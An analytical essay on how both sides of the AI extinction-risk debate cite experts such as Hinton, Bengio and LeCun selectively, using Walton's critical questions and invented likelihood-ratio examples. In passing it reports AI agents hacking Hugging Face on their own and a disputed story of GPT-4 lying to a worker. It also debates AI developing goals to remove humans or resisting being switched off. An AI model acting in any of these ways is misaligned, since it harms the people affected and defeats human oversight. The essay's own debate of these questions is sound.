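# Selective appeals to expert authority in the debate over AI risk

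## What an appeal to expert authority is, and when it is selective

An appeal to expert authority supports a claim by citing someone who knows the subject and accepts the claim. People on both sides of the debate over AI and human extinction argue this way. Risk proponents hold that advanced AI carries a serious chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Skeptics hold that this chance is negligible, unsupported or much exaggerated, though many of them worry about other harms from AI. Each camp can name distinguished scientists who agree with it.

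The standard case involves three experts, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks.

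Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about those risks and won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he gives a 10% to 20% probability that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. He worries that an AI pursuing some goal may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody intends harm, as Ma (2026) describes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

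Bengio is the most cited living scientist. In November 2026 he said "We're racing towards huge dangers", in a CBS News report of that title. The Chinese journalist 董 reports in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* that two months earlier Bengio had written that AI systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways.

LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now the founder of AMI Labs, told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun blames such incidents on badly designed containment, which he thinks engineers can fix.

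The three have disagreed in public since at least autumn 2023. A year earlier, according to VentureBeat, Hinton and LeCun had both disputed critics' claim that deep learning had "hit a wall".

A reader can easily encounter only one side of this disagreement. Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. A month later, the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, introduced LeCun as a world-renowned scholar and Turing Award winner and quoted him calling an AI takeover science fiction, without mentioning Hinton or Bengio. Academic writing has milder cases. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) introduces Hinton as a Nobel laureate and Bengio as a Turing laureate, but gives LeCun's opposing view without his credentials. Nothing in these accounts is false, but all three men won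 the Turing Award, so whatever it shows about competence in deep learning applies equally to each of them.

### Existential risk and P(doom)

Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it a subjective probability and notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. Some people count only extinction as doom, while others include permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization.

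Hinton's estimate illustrates the problem, because sources give different numbers and attach them to different outcomes. Constantin applies the 10% to 20% to the end of humanity in the coming decades, while Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) applies the same range to societal collapse. In a BBC interview in September 2026, Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate for AI killing everyone within ten years and said that 1% would be silly. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which reported those remarks on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to make the estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%.

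Some deference on Hinton's part probably explains that last gap. Deference is moving one's own belief towards an expert's because the expert holds it, without judging the expert's argument. In June 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression, and 10% to 20% as his view after taking everything into account, including other people's opinions.

### When relying on an expert is reasonable

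Few people can check for themselves whether a drug works or a bridge will hold. An expert's opinion helps them because someone who has studied a subject is more likely to affirm a claim about it when the claim is true than when it is false. That difference is enough to make the opinion evidence, even if experts are often wrong.

Logic textbooks long filed the appeal to authority under fallacies. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats it instead as a reasonable but defeasible form of argument, meaning that it supports its conclusion only until further information defeats it. In its simplest form, a person is an expert in some field, the claim belongs to that field, the person asserts the claim, and so one may plausibly take it to be true. Walton pairs this with six critical questions:

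- Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert? Under this heading Walton also asks whether the person is biased, honest and conscientious.
- Field: does the person's expertise lie in the field the claim belongs to?
- Opinion: what did the person actually say, and does it imply the claim?
- Trustworthiness: is the person reliable as a source?
- Consistency: does the claim fit what other experts assert?
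- Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence?

Once someone asks one of these questions, the argument lapses until it is adequately answered, and each good answer strengthens the argument. Walton adds that some questions have this effect as soon as they are asked, while others need evidence behind them. An accusation of bias plausibly needs evidence, since anyone can make one. It is a mistake to treat an expert's word as beyond question, or to keep relying on it after a fair question has gone unanswered. Walton thinks the temptation to do so is strong, because a halo effect makes people reluctant to challenge an authority and makes those who do look presumptuous. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, he writes that an expert's opinion can overwhelm a person's own judgement even when the experts are divided.

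Several of the questions apply to Hinton's estimate. He has given various figures, which makes the opinion question hard to answer, and LeCun's dissent raises the consistency question. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, raised the question of backup evidence in September 2026: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." As Scribner points out, Hinton had conceded much of this a month earlier by telling CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". By Constantin's account, Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus comparison relies on the 10% figure, so it can't answer an objection to that figure. That leaves Hinton's judgement that the probability is far from tiny, which is a weaker claim than a number but still some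 evidence if he judges such things better than chance.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that all arguments from expert opinion are weak, citing studies in which experts were only slightly more accurate than chance. In response, Walton keeps the argument form but questions each instance of it.

### What makes an appeal selective

Walton's six questions test one appeal at a time. A person could fairly ask all six about an appeal to Hinton and none about an appeal to LeCun. The first assessment would be sound on its own, but the overall result would be lopsided.

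People appeal to authority selectively when they accept an expert's opinion, or a type of expert evidence, if it supports their view, but discount it if it does not, using a rule they do not apply to experts who agree with them. People can do this without intending to. Identifying it requires at least two cases, because the fault is in the pattern.

People tend to confuse three habits that should be judged differently. One is citing only the experts who agree with the speaker. This is selective even when every quotation is accurate, because the audience never learns how many experts the speaker left out.

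People can give experts unequal weight without being selective if they state a reason and apply it to everyone it fits. For example, they might trust a virologist over a surgeon about an epidemic. The reason may be a bad one, but then the mistake is about expertise, and others can openly dispute it.

The remaining habit is changing the reason for trusting or dismissing an expert from case to case. Someone might dismiss Hinton's 10% because no research supports the number, then accept LeCun's near-zero estimate, which is also a personal judgement. Or they might dismiss LeCun because he runs an AI company, then treat a warning from the head of another AI company as an insider's admission. This kind of selectivity is hard to catch because each reason sounds like one of Walton's questions.

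An experiment on climate change shows how readily people become selective about which experts they trust. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) tested whether people's values shape what they believe about expert opinion. In one part of the study, members of the public judged an imaginary scientist whose credentials stayed the same while his position varied. When he wrote that the risk from global warming was high, 87% of participants on the left called him trustworthy and knowledgeable, against 23% on the right, according to Pacific Standard. When he wrote that the risk was low, the figures were 47% and 86%. The split was similar for a scientist who called concealed handguns highly risky, at 80% to 23%, according to The Journalist's Resource.

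Some of this is defensible, because a person with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt the competence of anyone who denies it. But large shares of both groups rated the same man's expertise lower when he held the opinion they rejected, so at least one group misjudged his expertise because of a mistaken belief. The study concerned laypeople and climate, so it doesn't show how far AI researchers do the same.

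### Twenty experts

An example with invented numbers shows how much selection weakens an appeal to expert authority. Suppose there are 20 prominent experts on some claim, and each agrees with it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. These experts are decent but far from perfect.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly news about these experts supports the claim. It is how many times more likely the news would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the news is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the news should not change one's belief. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by the ratio gives the new odds. For example, a belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which a ratio of 9 would turn into even odds.

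Suppose an advocate announces that a prominent expert agrees with the claim. If the advocate was free to search all 20 experts for a supporter, the audience learns only that at least one agrees. The probability of that is almost 1 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 0.9992, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.0008, so the announcement is almost no evidence for the claim. Three supporters found this way would be only slightly stronger evidence.

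If we instead learn that exactly 14 of the 20 agree and six do not, each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each disagreement divides them by the same amount. The six disagreements cancel six of the agreements, so the odds are multiplied by (7/3)⁸, or about 880.

| What one learns | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 20 agrees | 1.0008 | 10.0% |
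| At least three of the 20 agree | 1.04 | 10.3% |
| One expert, picked at random, agrees | 2.3 | 21% |
| Exactly 14 of the 20 agree, judging independently | about 880 | 99% |
| The same, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 | about 5 | 36% |

In the bottom row, the experts' accuracy is closer to the one Mizrahi has in mind. A 14-to-6 majority then multiplies the odds that the majority is right by about 5 instead of 880, so the strength of the appeal depends heavily on how well experts judge this sort of question.

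The experts' independence matters just as much. If the 14 all took their opinion from one colleague and the six took theirs from another, there are only two judgements, one for and one against, and the ratio is 1.

Changing one's reasons for excluding experts can do more damage than leaving names out. Someone who knows the full tally and dislikes it might exclude ten of the 14 supporters, some for their employer, some for their age, and some for working in the wrong subfield, without asking whether the six opponents have the same faults. Each exclusion may sound reasonable, but four supporters now face six opponents. The ratio is then (3/7)², or about 0.18, so strong evidence for the claim has become evidence against it.

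The three prize winners' opinions together provide only modest evidence. A committee picked them for their work on deep learning, so quoting all three involves no selection by opinion. With the invented probabilities, two in favour and one against give a ratio of 7/3, the same as a single randomly picked expert in favour. Even that ratio is probably too high, since colleagues who built a field together are unlikely to have formed their views independently.

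The AI debate has no agreed list of experts and no complete count of their opinions. People instead cite eminent individuals, surveys and signed statements. A speaker cites individuals one at a time and chooses which ones. Surveys record a defined group's answers to the same questions, including opposing views, but only from those who reply. Signed statements list those who agree and omit everyone who declined or never saw the text. In a recent example, an open letter of October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Field's introduction uses all three kinds of authority in quick succession: the laureates, a May 2023 statement on extinction risk, and a survey of thousands of researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

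## How people who warn of AI catastrophe use expert authority

People who warn of AI catastrophe often cite experts to defend themselves. For years critics told them that nobody who built AI shared their worry. That is a claim about what researchers think, so naming researchers who are worried is a fair rebuttal.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander appealed to expert authority in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He recalled that around 2007 people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were concerned, people objected that real experts were not. Alexander complained that articles making this point kept quoting the same few researchers, such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who was then at the Chinese search company Baidu.

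His counter-list had ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good. Each of the ten had high standing in AI and several strong statements on record. The best known was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, who had written that highly capable machines with the wrong values might cause "species-ending problems".

Alexander's list refutes the claim that "no real expert is worried", since a few counterexamples are enough to do that. It is much weaker as evidence of danger, because he went looking for names that fitted. His criteria were also broad. A researcher could qualify by expecting machines to overtake people soon, without thinking this would be a disaster. The list includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed a future run by machines.

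Alexander didn't claim in 2015 that his list settled anything. He thought the two camps were closer than the press suggested, because both wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and neither wanted to ban AI research. He quoted LeCun, who said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for precautions, but who cited Bengio's reassurance that "we have quite a bit of time".

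Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, shared Alexander's list with its readers. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, called it a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions. But Alexander had profiled only people who met his criteria, so a reader who took that description literally would have badly overestimated how worried the field was.

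Some people who warn of AI catastrophe have preferred not to rely on polls of experts. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled AI researchers and argued that the results refuted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for worry. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that *Superintelligence* had made an impact because of its argument, which a poll of researchers doesn't address.

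### Two of the three prize winners

The rebuttal became much easier in May 2023, when Hinton left Google and Bengio published a blog post on how "rogue AIs" might arise. People who warn of AI catastrophe could now say that two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning agreed with them.

A video script by the writer jai, posted on a forum for effective altruists, is an example of this argument. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and it has funded much of the work on AI risk. The script quotes LeCun as saying that the people who are terrified of human-level AI are rarely the people who build AI models. jai answers that LeCun misrepresents the field, since both of his co-winners and the heads of the three leading AI companies take the danger seriously. jai concludes only that, while people may still object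 to the idea of extreme AI risk, they can no longer call it a fringe idea that real experts ignore.

That much is correct, even if Hinton and Bengio turn out to be wrong about the risk. jai goes further and calls the concern "considerable and growing". A handful of famous names can't show that concern is growing among researchers in general.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used names more aggressively that October. In a post on X reproduced by DailyAI, he asked LeCun for arguments and said that the arguments of "Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis & Amodei" could not be refuted with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". That is true of any argument, whoever makes it, so the names were there to add weight. Tegmark didn't say in the post what the seven had argued.

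The names on Tegmark's list were also an odd mixture. Turing died in 1954, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun accused the three executives of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. Tegmark would have done better to leave the executives out, because including them let LeCun talk about their motives instead of Hinton's reasons.

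### Treating disagreement as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's online supplement includes a page, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, that quotes eleven people, all of whom signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce one of them, Ilya Sutskever, as one of the three most cited scientists in AI, along with Hinton and Bengio. Those three agree about the risk, but the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award are split two to one. Citations and the award are both reasonable ways to identify leading experts, but a reader who sees only the citation ranking would miss that disagreement.

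For Hinton, they give only his independent impression of more than 50%, not his lower overall estimate, which takes other experts' views into account. There is a decent reason to use independent impressions when combining several experts' views, because overall estimates would count some of those views twice. But a reader who wants to know what Hinton believes, all things considered, needs the lower figure.

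Yudkowsky and Soares put little faith in such numbers, which they complain people in Silicon Valley trade "a bit like baseball cards". But they ask readers to take the numbers as a sign that experts throughout the field see an emergency. This matters more now that the numbers have a mass audience. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people had just discovered by September 2026 that leading researchers make these estimates.

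Another page of the supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, deals with the skeptics. Here Yudkowsky and Soares name LeCun and Ng and say plainly that the three laureates are divided. They then argue that the division is itself a bad sign:

1. Experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this deeply about how a machine works.
2. AI experts do, so the field is immature, at a stage the book compares to alchemy.
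3. Immaturity usually keeps people safe. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic nature of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb.
4. AI is different, because companies "grow" their systems by training and can make them more powerful without understanding them.
5. The disagreement should therefore worry people.

Citing two of three laureates and then calling the field immature looks inconsistent. If researchers understand AI so poorly that their leaders can't tell whether it will kill everyone, then Hinton's alarm is about as weak as evidence as LeCun's calm, and a two-to-one majority among the laureates doesn't change that. The laureates can still be cited to show that the field is divided, since that requires only that they know the subject as well as anyone and disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly cite them for this purpose. They concede that disagreement among experts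 doesn't establish their book's thesis, and they tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

Some people who warn of AI catastrophe use an analogy in which physicists grow nuclear devices that nobody understands. Two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warn of deadly radiation and ask people to look at their arguments, while the remaining third replies that this sounds ridiculous. The analogy uses the two-thirds as a majority vote and gives arguments only to the worried side. But LeCun, whom the remaining third represents, does have an argument, that machines won't seek survival or power unless people build such drives into them. Russell answers it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), arguing that a machine with almost any goal will try to survive because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off.

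Even without the analogy, the field's immaturity supports a weaker claim than the one in the book's title. If nobody understands these systems, nobody should be confident that they are safe, and for an extinction risk that may be reason enough to stop. But the same ignorance is a reason to doubt a confident prediction that everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares need their own arguments to support that prediction, and I suspect they would agree.

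Anyone who treats disagreement as evidence must also follow "conservation of expected evidence", a principle the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *Against Modesty's Bailey* (2026). Someone who knows that future news can only raise their belief should have raised it already. So if some possible findings about expert opinion would be evidence of danger, others must be evidence against it.

Suppose a person starts out with a 30% belief that AI is extremely dangerous, and expects the following (the numbers are invented):

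| What the experts turn out to think | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | A belief of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all are alarmed | 30% | 10% | 56% |
| They are divided | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Nearly all are calm | 10% | 40% | 10% |

Someone who warns of AI catastrophe can treat expert disagreement as mild evidence of danger, but only if they would have treated widespread calm as fairly strong evidence of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have called global thermonuclear war a serious risk, and they contrast this with the division among experts over AI. They evidently regard agreement on danger as informative, so to be consistent they should also have given some weight to experts' calm when it was more common.

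### How risk proponents treated calm researchers before 2023

Critics accuse people who warn of AI catastrophe of inconsistency. While most prominent AI researchers seemed unconcerned, they argued that AI researchers' opinions shouldn't count for much, but they began quoting AI researchers once Hinton and Bengio spoke out. The charge fits some authors much better than others.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) is a clear example of selective appeal to expert authority. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls most AI researchers the "Wrong Experts", because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. An expert on cement, he says, need not know where a building's emergency exits should go. He adds that the majority view among researchers is irrelevant, since two and two would still make four if every mathematician believed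 otherwise. Yet he also defines "AI risk denial" as contradicting the scientific consensus, and his evidence for that consensus is open letters signed by "thousands of leading practitioners". If majority opinion is irrelevant, so are these signatures. And if only safety specialists count as experts, most of the practitioners don't, and neither did Hinton or Bengio when they spoke out, since they had spent their careers building neural networks.

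Yudkowsky's early criticism was about timing. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered, and one of the answers was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. Yudkowsky concluded that they had "no models" of progress to support their confidence about the distant future, and that they were saying what sounded respectable.

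That was a good test, and it didn't depend on whether Yudkowsky liked the panel's conclusion. But in the same essay he dismissed a survey of AI researchers. Some respondents gave even odds that machines would take over every occupation within 121 years, while others, asked about every task, gave even odds within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that they were being asked to estimate something they couldn't. The survey was the first round of the AI Impacts series, and the supplement's page of worried experts opens with a result from the 2022 round. That result concerns how bad AI's effects might be, which is a different question, but he and Soares should still give readers some reason to think that people who couldn't predict when automation would arrive can judge the chance of extinction.

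Russell used expert authority more fairly. In a 2019 article, he accused unworried colleagues of "denial" and suspected that tribalism was behind a report's claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible. He also named Turing, Good and other eminent people who had worried about AI, but only to answer Etzioni, who had attributed the worry to fear and ignorance. He spent most of the article on the skeptics' arguments.

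Alexander half-jokingly opened his *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's *Human Compatible* with a rule that openly favours one side. Under this rule, a law of the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. Russell says superintelligent AI is possible, so by Clarke's law we should listen to him. The law makes some sense, because a thing is possible if there is even one route to it, and showing that it is impossible means ruling out every route. But few people in this debate now argue about mere possibility, and Clarke's law can't help anyone choose between a 10% risk and a negligible one.

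Five years earlier Alexander had stated a fairer rule. A reader of his 2015 post suggested that believers in powerful AI are more likely to enter the field, so it isn't surprising to find some there. Alexander replied that people may distrust AI researchers as biased, as long as they don't also distrust outsiders as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader objected that both groups could be untrustworthy. That is possible, but anyone who believes it has to stop quoting LeCun too. The rule applies equally to people who warn of AI catastrophe, who can't dismiss calm AI researchers as the wrong kind of expert and then present alarmed ones as insiders.

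Mowshowitz offers an answer to the charge. He thinks deference is for people who can't give a question enough attention. Once someone understands the question and why an expert holds a view, the expert's opinion may stop being evidence for them. In his post he defends Yudkowsky, who had been told to respect certain people but did not consider them his equals on the subject, and so refused to adopt their longer timelines. On this account, Yudkowsky never relied on Hinton's opinion for his own view, and he quotes Hinton for readers who have less time. I find this coherent, but it means that those readers should hear about experts who are not alarmed on the same terms. In 2017 Yudkowsky was telling readers to discount those experts.

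People who warn of AI catastrophe don't all defer to the same authorities. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that effective altruists shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight. Yudkowsky had thought about the topic for longer than almost anyone, but Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's history of dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at least cancelled that out. Inconsistency has to be judged person by person, and someone who started quoting Hinton in 2023 but had never dismissed LeCun isn't being inconsistent.

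### What a change of mind is worth

Soon after Hinton and Bengio spoke out, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many risk proponents write, asked how much the laureates' opinions should count. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* begins with the contributor's friend, who had been unconvinced until Hinton's remarks that May persuaded him.

The author credits the three laureates with backing neural networks for years when few others did. But they had done little recent cutting-edge work, may have been right about neural networks partly for the wrong reasons, and had failed to foresee how fast AI would advance. The author also thinks that forecasting superintelligence has "no real experts" of the kind physics had for the atomic bomb. The author concludes that the three deserve more weight than most other sources, but that a single expert should count for less here than on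 most questions, so the friend had shifted position too far.

The post's rule is even-handed. The author discounts researchers whose approaches to AI achieved less than deep learning did, including both Judea Pearl, who is worried about AI, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not. The same rule gives LeCun as much credit as Hinton, which is another reason the friend shouldn't have changed their view so much on Hinton's word alone.

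The best defense of the friend is that Hinton had changed his mind. Someone who has been alarmed for twenty years would probably be alarmed today whatever the latest systems were like, so their alarm is weak evidence about those systems. Hinton had spent his career on this technology and told an interviewer that he partly regretted it, which is not a conclusion people usually reach through wishful thinking.

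Some more invented numbers show how strong this reply can be. Suppose that a calm expert who studies the new systems has a 40% chance of becoming alarmed if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each expert who becomes alarmed then multiplies the odds of danger by 4, and each who stays calm multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. Two who become alarmed and one who stays calm multiply the odds by about 11, far more than the 7/3 from counting two opinions against one.

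But each comparable expert who looked at the same systems and didn't change their mind lowers the ratio. With seven such holdouts it drops just below 1, and two famous conversions become very slightly reassuring. So the reply works only if one also asks how many holdouts there are, and it is weaker if one convert influenced the other.

It also matters why an expert changed their mind. According to a comment under the LessWrong post, Hinton became concerned while working on a learning method inspired by the brain, when he realised that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, was going to beat any such method. Few people are better placed to judge that, but it bears directly on how capable AI could become and only indirectly on whether capable AI would harm people. The same may be true of Bengio, if he was calm earlier because he thought there was plenty of time. Their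 changes of mind are therefore weaker evidence that powerful AI will be lethal than that it is coming sooner than they had thought.

An expert's change of mind answers the charge of inconsistency only if it removes the original reason for dismissing that expert. Someone who ignored AI researchers in 2017 because they hadn't thought about AI risk can reasonably listen to Hinton once he has. Yampolskiy can't use this reply, because he objected that the researchers worked in the wrong field, and Hinton didn't change fields.

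Anyone who cites experts who came to fear AI catastrophe as evidence also has to count experts who changed their minds in the other direction. Yampolskiy mentions in passing that Etzioni, one of the skeptics he criticises, was an early leader in AI safety, which he calls interesting. But Etzioni may never have feared extinction, in which case he did not change his mind.

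## How skeptics of AI catastrophe use expert authority

Skeptics of AI catastrophe argue that the people who build AI know its limits best, and that most of them aren't worried about extinction. They complain that the public thinks otherwise because journalists keep quoting the same few alarmed scientists.

Some of this is very plausible. A researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone has a strong reason to sign letters and give interviews, while one without that fear simply carries on working. Editors also have more use for worried researchers. The public could therefore hear mostly from them even if nearly all researchers were calm.

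In *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter, Andrew Ng relayed an argument that Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning made soon after the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. By Ng's account, Manning thinks the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" that builds useful software and doesn't share the views of the loud people who talk about extinction. In October 2023, The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reported a call for people who don't believe in extinction threats to speak up.

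An appeal to a quiet majority is hard to check because its members haven't stated their opinions. A 2024 University College London survey found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their chief worry, but people can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%, many people took it for a gaffe or marketing. Axios pointed out that some of the most influential people in AI had been voicing the same worry for years. Manning could still be right that the alarmed researchers are a minority, since their prominence doesn't show how many others agree with them.

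The press does cover experts who are calm about AI. Fortune (2023) covered LeCun's optimism in June and introduced him as one of the three "godfathers" of AI. But skeptics have caught reporters exaggerating what AI can do. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, gave an example that month in an interview with The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't use the web, and that a person had suggested hiring someone and had done all the typing.

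This is the builders' argument at its best, because Mitchell knew the system and corrected a false story about it. But the correction was about one model in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own.

LeCun and Bengio hardly disagreed about the AI of 2023. Bengio told The Hub that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself and that such systems lacked some ingredients of intelligence, and LeCun also thought they lacked essential components. They disagreed about what would happen once someone added those components, and experience building today's systems doesn't settle that. LeCun partly conceded this when he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because nobody had invented the design yet. If so, neither his experience nor Bengio's is much help in predicting how the eventual design will behave. Some skeptics go further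 and say that nobody is an expert on the question.

### LeCun, Ng and Mitchell on whom to believe

In 2023 LeCun gave several reasons for trusting some experts over others, including that the people terrified of human-level AI rarely build AI models. Judging experts by whether they build models doesn't exclude Hinton or Bengio, who have both built them.

In June, Rudyard Griffiths of The Hub asked LeCun what he would have to see to become as concerned as Hinton. LeCun said that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" two or three months earlier, when he realised that human-level AI was closer than he had thought. LeCun added that other people had been thinking about the consequences for a long time and didn't agree that an intelligent system would necessarily dominate.

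It is reasonable to give a new worry less weight than a long-considered one, because the person who holds it may not have had time to find its flaws. But the same reasoning gives more weight to Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were warning about AI years before Hinton was. The objection to Hinton is also weaker now, because he has had more than three years to reconsider and is still worried.

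By the autumn LeCun was criticizing the character of some technology leaders. According to VentureBeat, he said they were genuinely worried about existential risk but wrong, and that an "unwarranted superiority complex" led them to trust themselves with AI but not the public. This was milder than Ng's accusation, in the Australian Financial Review, that big technology companies were "lying" about some risks to bring in strict regulation and shut out competitors. Neither remark accounts for Hinton, who had left Google by then.

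LeCun's changing tests don't make his position wrong, since he also had his engineering argument that people can leave out any drive to dominate.

Ng's June letter is a better model of how to treat experts who disagree, because he took their standing as a reason to look harder at the question without letting it settle the answer. He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. He listed people who shared his doubts, including Manning, the linguist Emily Bender and the investor Marc Andreessen. He also said that his high regard for some of the worried scientists gave him a duty to keep an open mind, and that he was arranging to talk to people who might explain the danger to him.

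Mitchell distrusted AI insiders. When Griffiths suggested that AI scientists, like other groups, might have an inflated idea of their own importance, Mitchell agreed and said that some of them "believe their own speculations" too strongly. She added that calling one's AI system powerful enough to destroy humanity is great marketing.

Under LeCun's first test, the public should trust the people who build AI, but Mitchell suspects that building it can make people overrate it. Her warning could apply to LeCun too. He told Griffiths that he had a potential solution to the safety problem, but that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". A moment later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

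### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" on 22 June 2023 in Toronto, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it. LeCun and Bengio had both won the Turing Award, so neither side could win on credentials.

Griffiths, who moderated the debate, interviewed the four speakers beforehand, and Tegmark appealed to authority more than the others did. He cited Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that people would most likely lose control to machines, and he was encouraged that a "who's who in AI" had just signed the statement on extinction risk. But he also said that three years earlier most AI researchers had expected machines to need decades to master language, and that they had all been wrong. A profession that misjudged its own subject so badly is an unreliable authority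 on what comes next, even if, as Tegmark could reply, its mistake was to expect too little.

Bengio said that many experts, including his opponent LeCun, thought AI smarter than people could arrive in just a few years. A concession from an opponent is usually good evidence, because the opponent has no wish to help. But LeCun gave Griffiths no date and stressed how much was missing, so Bengio may have made him sound more committed to that timeline than he was.

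On stage, Mitchell rejected her opponents' authority outright and called their fears ungrounded speculation, while LeCun relied on his engineering argument. Their reasons for opposing the motion partly conflicted. LeCun expected people to build superhuman AI eventually and to control it, whereas Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in the near future. If LeCun was right about where the technology was going, Mitchell's main reason for calm was only temporary. Counting them as two experts for the same view overlooks that each doubted part of the other's case.

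Before the Munk debate on AI, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The official result in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) is a swing of three percentage points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners because the series awards victory to whichever side gains support. Another count showed support for the motion falling to 61%. The voting system apparently broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied.

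The skeptics won the debate, but most of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, so both sides can truthfully cite the result in their favor. In a headline that Munk Debates (2023) shared, The Hub emphasized the majority view, reporting that AI poses an existential threat according to the crowd, "although a few were persuaded otherwise".

The scoring also favours the side that starts out behind, because it has more people left to persuade. If both teams were equally convincing and each won over one in ten of the other side's initial supporters, the motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, taking its support from 67% to 63.6%. This 3.4-point swing against the motion is slightly larger than the official result. Munk Debates wrote that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but in this example 10% did, and most of the changes cancelled out.

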